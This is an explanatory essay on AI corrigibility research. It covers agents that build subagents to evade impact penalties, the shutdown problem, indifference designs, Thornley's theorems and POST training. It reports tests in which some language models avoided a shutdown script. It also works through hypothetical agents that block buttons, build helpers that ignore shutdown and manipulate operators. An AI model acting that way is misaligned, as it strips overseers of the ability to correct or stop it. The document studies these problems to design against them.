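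Turner called the trick clever but thought his proposal had two defences against it. The first was a long-term penalty, which compares futures in which the agent stops and does nothing until the end of a long period. A half-finished takeover would still affect that comparison. The second was "intent verification", which rejects any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Building a device to delay its own plan fails that test.

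The commenter then proposed a second device that would undo the agent's effects if it detected that the agent had stopped for good. This would keep the takeover out of the long-term penalty. Turner answered that undoing effects takes energy and has effects of its own, and that intent verification would reject this device too.

The commenter doubted that intent verification could allow useful work. Suppose making a paperclip takes five actions. After the first, an agent that simply maximised paperclips would abandon the unfinished clip and seize control, so the first action wouldn't help that agent and the test would reject the action. Turner accepted that the test might reject some good actions and left open how to tune it. His answer deals with the devices, but it doesn't show that one test can block them and still let the agent finish a paperclip.

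Armstrong similarly doubted whether a test that requires progress towards the goal would work. Taking care not to crush a baby slows an agent down, so the test might not distinguish restraint from evasion. Turner replied that a restrained plan can still serve the goal better than doing nothing.

### Changing what the penalty compares

In 2020, Turner suggested replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's main goal. The agent would be penalised only for becoming better able to achieve that goal than if it had done nothing. A subagent that kept this penalty at zero would have to hold the agent back from achieving its main goal, so he thought the agent would have no reason to build one.

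Armstrong found a way around this too. Suppose the agent needs ten turns to build a subagent with the same main goal. The agent programs the subagent to wait one turn before starting if it is ready on turn 10, and to start immediately if it is ready on turn 11. The subagent starts work on the goal on turn 11 in both cases, so the agent is never better off continuing to build than pausing for a turn. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that agents evade the penalty by restricting themselves. He expected to find a better design, but the problem had persisted through his other improvements, which he took as some evidence that it was hard.

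A critic pointed out that the change also had a drawback, because a penalty based on the agent's own goal can't prevent ordinary side effects, even in principle. For example, breaking a vase doesn't make a coin-collecting agent any better at collecting coins, so the agent would incur no penalty for it.

The language-model judges that Overman and Bayati used score the action, not what the agent could do later, so Armstrong's argument doesn't directly apply to them. But the judges would have to predict from a robot's program what it would do, including in situations like Bob being on.

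In both forms of the subagent problem, the effect occurs outside what the designers check. Alice meets her limit in worlds where Bob is off, but her robot acts in a world where he is on. An agent with an attainable-utility penalty keeps its own abilities steady while a subagent gains new ones. Widening either check would create a new problem. If Alice's penalty covered the actual world, she would withhold the coordinate and the asteroid would hit. If an agent's penalty covered everyone's abilities, the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming more capable, unless its designers could define the difference between a person and a subagent.

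## What do the results mean for making an agent accept shutdown?

Designers can remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown by making it indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. But until someone presses the button, the agent plans only for worlds in which nobody does. It therefore has no reason to keep the button working or to build helpers that obey the button, just as an agent with a restricted objective has no reason to make things go well in the worlds its objective excludes.

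The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition, an agent that did nothing would solve the problem.

### Why would an agent resist?

An agent can do little to achieve its goals once someone has switched it off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a general argument by Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with further options, or a permanent off state. Suppose the agent could settle in any of ten states, including being off, and each state had a random reward. Being off would be best only one time in ten, so staying on would be better for nine in ten goals chosen this way. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise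 their long-run average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

Counting possible goals doesn't show which goals training will produce. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this objection to a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to perfect behaviour in the situations the agent has met. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is still at least as likely to steal an albino snake as to walk away from it. Thorstad replies that current systems generalise far better than this. He adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that staying on might serve some of them at the expense of others.

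Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests. In the most thorough study Thorstad found, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by also telling them how to comply. The models had a task to finish and conflicting orders, so their resistance is weak evidence that they wanted to stay on. The results do show that obedience can depend on wording, which is one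 reason to look for a design that makes obedience more dependable.

### Indifference to the button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong asked for more than an agent that leaves its button alone. They call an agent corrigible if it meets four requirements:

- It tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
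- It tends to repair safety measures such as the button, or at least reports that they have broken.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds new agents.

They examined how far Armstrong's utility indifference would meet these requirements. The agent has a normal utility function, N, for worlds in which nobody presses the button, and a shutdown utility function, S, which rewards it for turning off after a press. Utility indifference adds a correction that makes the agent expect equal utility whether or not anyone presses the button.

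*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses a theorem from *Corrigibility* to describe the result. Before anyone can press the button, the agent chooses whatever maximises E[N | no press], as if a press were impossible, so it treats worlds with a press like excluded worlds. After a press, S rewards the agent for turning off, which gives it a stake in those worlds that an agent with an ordinary restricted objective would lack. But by then it may have lost the ability to shut everything down.

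Suppose Ruth can press a button at noon to stop the gardening machine, but the wire from the button is frayed and carries the signal only half the time. The machine has four options in the morning. The last column gives its score under a different design, causal indifference.

| Morning plan | Rows planted if nobody presses | Chance that something keeps running after a press | Score under causal indifference |
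|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mend the wire, then plant | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Cut the wire, then plant | 9 | 1 | −11 |
| Build a helper that ignores the button | 15 | 1 | −5 |

With utility indifference, the machine considers only the rows it would plant if nobody pressed the button. It won't cut the wire or mend it, because either would mean planting one row fewer. It builds the helper, which goes on digging even if Ruth presses the button and the machine turns itself off. Soares and his co-authors found these weaknesses in general form. As Carey and Everitt summarise them, the agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment that it uses only for shutdown, to make sure it receives the right instruction, or to avoid building agents that resist correction.

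### Preparing for a press

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, gives the agent a stake in both kinds of world from the start. The agent considers what would happen if something outside its control fixed the button as unpressed, and what would happen if something fixed it as pressed. It then maximises

E[N | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)],

where "do" means that the agent's own choice can't affect whether the press happens. This is a path-specific objective like the one Farquhar and colleagues used, with the cut between the agent's earlier actions and the instruction.

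In the table, S is −20 if anything is still running after a press and 0 otherwise. The machine now mends the wire. Any penalty above 6 would work here, but with a penalty of 1 the machine would still build the helper.

Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep people properly informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent can manipulate its operator, who may then fail to ask for shutdown even when they want it. Manipulation also helps the agent with its ordinary task. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and then obey whatever instruction the operator gives. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down would have given 0.

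Carey and Everitt set out three conditions that would protect the operator, and call a policy that meets them shutdown instructable:

- **Obedience.** The agent, with any subagents, shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse for them, given what they know.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 stands for an acceptable outcome.

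If all three hold, the agent's policy also gives the person an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant person asks the agent to shut down and it obeys. In every other case continuing is at least as good, so the person does no worse than by always shutting the agent down, which caution makes an acceptable outcome. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that nobody dared to switch it off.

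Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference can satisfy a weaker version of these conditions, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur but might not obey others. Their proof assumes that an indifferent agent leaves the person vigilant and does nothing that makes later obedience impossible. The frayed wire and the helper both violate the second assumption. Causal indifference can satisfy the full version and requires only that some obedient policy exists, but the proof still assumes that the agent will be cautious and leave the person vigilant. Indifference removes one motive for misleading people, but it doesn't give the agent any motive to inform them.

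Carey and Everitt also propose making obedience, vigilance and caution strict limits on whatever else the agent pursues. This would work if designers could state the conditions, but vigilance and caution refer to what is good for the person. If designers could write that down accurately, they could make it the agent's goal and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest that attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus might help with caution, since both favour effects that are small or reversible. Nayebi's ranking, which puts low impact just above the task, uses a measure of this kind. Even obedience needs a definition of shutdown, because suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could do harm.

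### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's theorems show why it is hard to get a useful agent that doesn't care when it shuts down. They make assumptions about the agent's preferences without specifying its goal.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely, without affecting anything else. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses, it will try to prevent a press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent

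- has preferences between options that don't depend on what else is available;
- thinks at least one step ahead;
- doesn't mind tampering with the button for its own sake;
- doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes it considers equally good;
- prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C;
- prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.

According to the Second Theorem, such an agent will often care whether anyone presses the button. The theorem keeps the assumptions about available options and consistent rankings, and adds completeness. Under completeness, an agent with no preference between two options considers them exactly equal, so any improvement to one breaks the tie. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If it always prefers more facts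 to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it would rather shut down at one time than the other.

The Third Theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to tamper with the button. It again assumes completeness and consistent rankings, and it also assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it is shut down. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and considers a day without discoveries no better than being off. It would then give up today's 50 facts to avoid being shut down before tomorrow's work. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to prevent or cause a shutdown later. An agent with no patience wouldn't make this sacrifice, but it also couldn't do any work whose benefits come only later.

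Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which drops something it wants to eat when told to. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, and an agent that cared about people's wishes would mind having defied them. The theorem's assumption that the agent doesn't mind tampering would then be false. Thornley doubts that designers could train an aversion to tampering that is general and strong enough, because tampering also includes building a decoy button, making threats and getting other agents to act for it. Thorstad answers that designers need such training only if the agent is already willing to cause a catastrophe after people have asked it to stop.

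Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that AI systems are likely to resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But designers want a shutdown button partly in case the agent's values or beliefs are wrong, and a request to shut down may not correct either. Thorstad cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to serve a person's preferences and treats the person's actions as evidence of those preferences. In Carey and Everitt's example of this method, the agent manipulates the operator in a way it believes will distort their request, then tries to correct for the distortion. If the agent is wrong about how the operator reacts, the operator's expected utility is −2/3. If it had left the operator alone and done what they asked, their expected utility would have been 2/3, regardless of how they react to manipulation.

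### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Armstrong's correction violates the first of Thornley's assumptions, because the size of the correction depends on the options the agent has. Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call this the POST-Agents Proposal, after "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until it shuts down. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

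In his 2025 account of the proposal, Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always picks A, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, yet always pick mint chocolate chip over mint. No set of three scores could represent these choices. A POST agent's choices between different lengths follow the same pattern, except that no improvement is large enough to make it prefer one length to another.

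Thornley argues that an agent like this wouldn't resist shutdown at random. A competent agent can't be certain how long it will run, so it never chooses between one length and another. Blocking the button might raise the chance of a long run from 10% to 90%, but both lengths remain possible whatever the agent does. Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between two results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, if an ice-cream shop chooses your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you would pick at random between the flavours yourself, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. It follows that a POST agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

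Further conditions give a stronger property, Neutrality+. The agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of different lengths, as if it were sure it couldn't affect them. In the notation used here, it picks the action a with the highest

score(a) = Σ w(l) · E[u | a, l], summed over all lengths l.

E[u | a, l] is the average utility if the agent takes action a and runs for length l, and w(l) is a weight that its actions can't change. An ordinary agent would replace w(l) with P(l | a), the probability of each length given its action.

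Suppose the gardening machine will run for either one day or two, and the two lengths have equal weight.

| Plan | Rows if it runs one day | Rows if it runs two days | Chance of two days | Ordinary expected utility | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant steadily | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 11 | 15 |
| Block the button, then plant | 9 | 19 | 0.9 | 18 | 14 |
| Prepare the soil, then plant | 4 | 30 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 17 |

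An ordinary agent blocks the button. For a neutral agent, blocking is worse than steady planting for either length of run, so it won't block the button whatever the weights are. With equal weights it prepares the soil, even if Ruth has said she will almost certainly switch it off tonight. One drawback of the design is that the agent can't make good use of information about how long it will run.

A neutral agent resembles a restricted one in that the actual probability of the event doesn't affect its choice. If the designers set the weight for one-day runs to zero, it would be a restricted agent that cared only about two-day worlds. It would then prefer a plan that produced no rows after one day and 31 after two, because 31 is more than 30. With equal weights, that plan scores 15.5, which is lower than the score for preparing the soil. A neutral agent gives weight to every run length, so it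 doesn't sacrifice results in one-day worlds for a tiny gain in two-day worlds.

But a neutral agent won't mend a frayed wire either. If mending it means planting one fewer row at each run length, and only makes a one-day run more likely, steady planting is better. Neutrality stops an agent from giving anything up to make shutdown more or less likely, so it doesn't meet the requirement in *Corrigibility* that an agent should tend to repair its shutdown button.

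### When neutrality isn't enough

Thornley's proof that the agent won't resist shutdown applies only when resisting has a downside for the agent. It doesn't rule out the agent blocking shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the best site. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

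The agent might also build helpers that aren't neutral. Thornley thinks copying itself would be easiest, and the copies would be neutral too. To make a capable helper that isn't neutral, the agent would probably have to run a training process, which people could watch for. This answers part of the objection from *Corrigibility*, but an agent that could hire an existing AI system wouldn't need to train one.

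A harder case is an agent that treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose the gardening machine reasons that if it blocked the button and was still running on the second day, it must be more powerful than it thought, and so could plant 40 rows by then instead of 19. Blocking the button would now score 24.5, the highest of the three plans. Thornley replies that surviving without resistance would also be good news, because it would suggest that people approved of the agent's work. He also argues that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail. In his example, a feeble attempt raises the chance of a longer run by only 0.0001. This is reassuring if the agent needs a lot of effort to succeed, but less so if it could disable the button with a single command.

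Incomplete preferences can also leave an agent open to exploitation. Someone who swaps mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, ends up with something worse than they started with. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent could avoid the loss without changing its preferences by making a plan and sticking to it.

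### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and his co-authors train for POST by reducing an agent's reward each time it repeats a trajectory length over a series of attempts. The agent can't observe or remember the lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing among them at random. In their first experiment, they trained simple agents in gridworlds, and the agents learned both to vary the length and to pursue their goal well at each length.

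*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents with deeper neural networks and to language models. In the test worlds, the networks scored 11% or 18% higher for usefulness than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers then tested the language models on a kind of choice that was not in their training, in which they could give something up to influence when they shut down. After training, the average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

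A fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown. A model with the Qwen probabilities would still do so about three times in ten if it sampled its answers, as language models usually do, but almost never if it always gave its most likely answer. *Towards shutdownable agents*, which covers four language models, compares models trained to be neutral with models fine-tuned on a conventional reward. The neutrality-trained models gave a share of answers that influenced shutdown that was 5 to 20 percentage points lower, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where the models had little to gain. These results suggest that the training carries over only partly to new situations. The Qwen and Llama models have about eight billion parameters each, so they are also much weaker than the agents the proposal is meant for.

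Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality reduces performance too much, and that the usefulness score doesn't reflect the loss. The score compares an agent's performance with the best possible performance in a run of the same length. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent pushes a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect a second coin. A conventional agent always extends the game and gets two coins. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5, yet both receive a perfect usefulness score. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and still have a perfect score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

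The loss should be smaller for an agent that is uncertain how long it will run, since by Thornley's argument it won't choose between lengths at random. It still won't give up anything to run longer, however much good it could do with the extra time. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a neutral robot won't give up anything to recharge its battery just to keep going. Designers could avoid this by counting only the shutdowns that people order, so that a flat battery would be a setback during a run rather than the end of it. But they would then have to teach the agent the difference, whereas Thornley's case for POST depends on POST being simpler to train than a general aversion to resisting shutdown.
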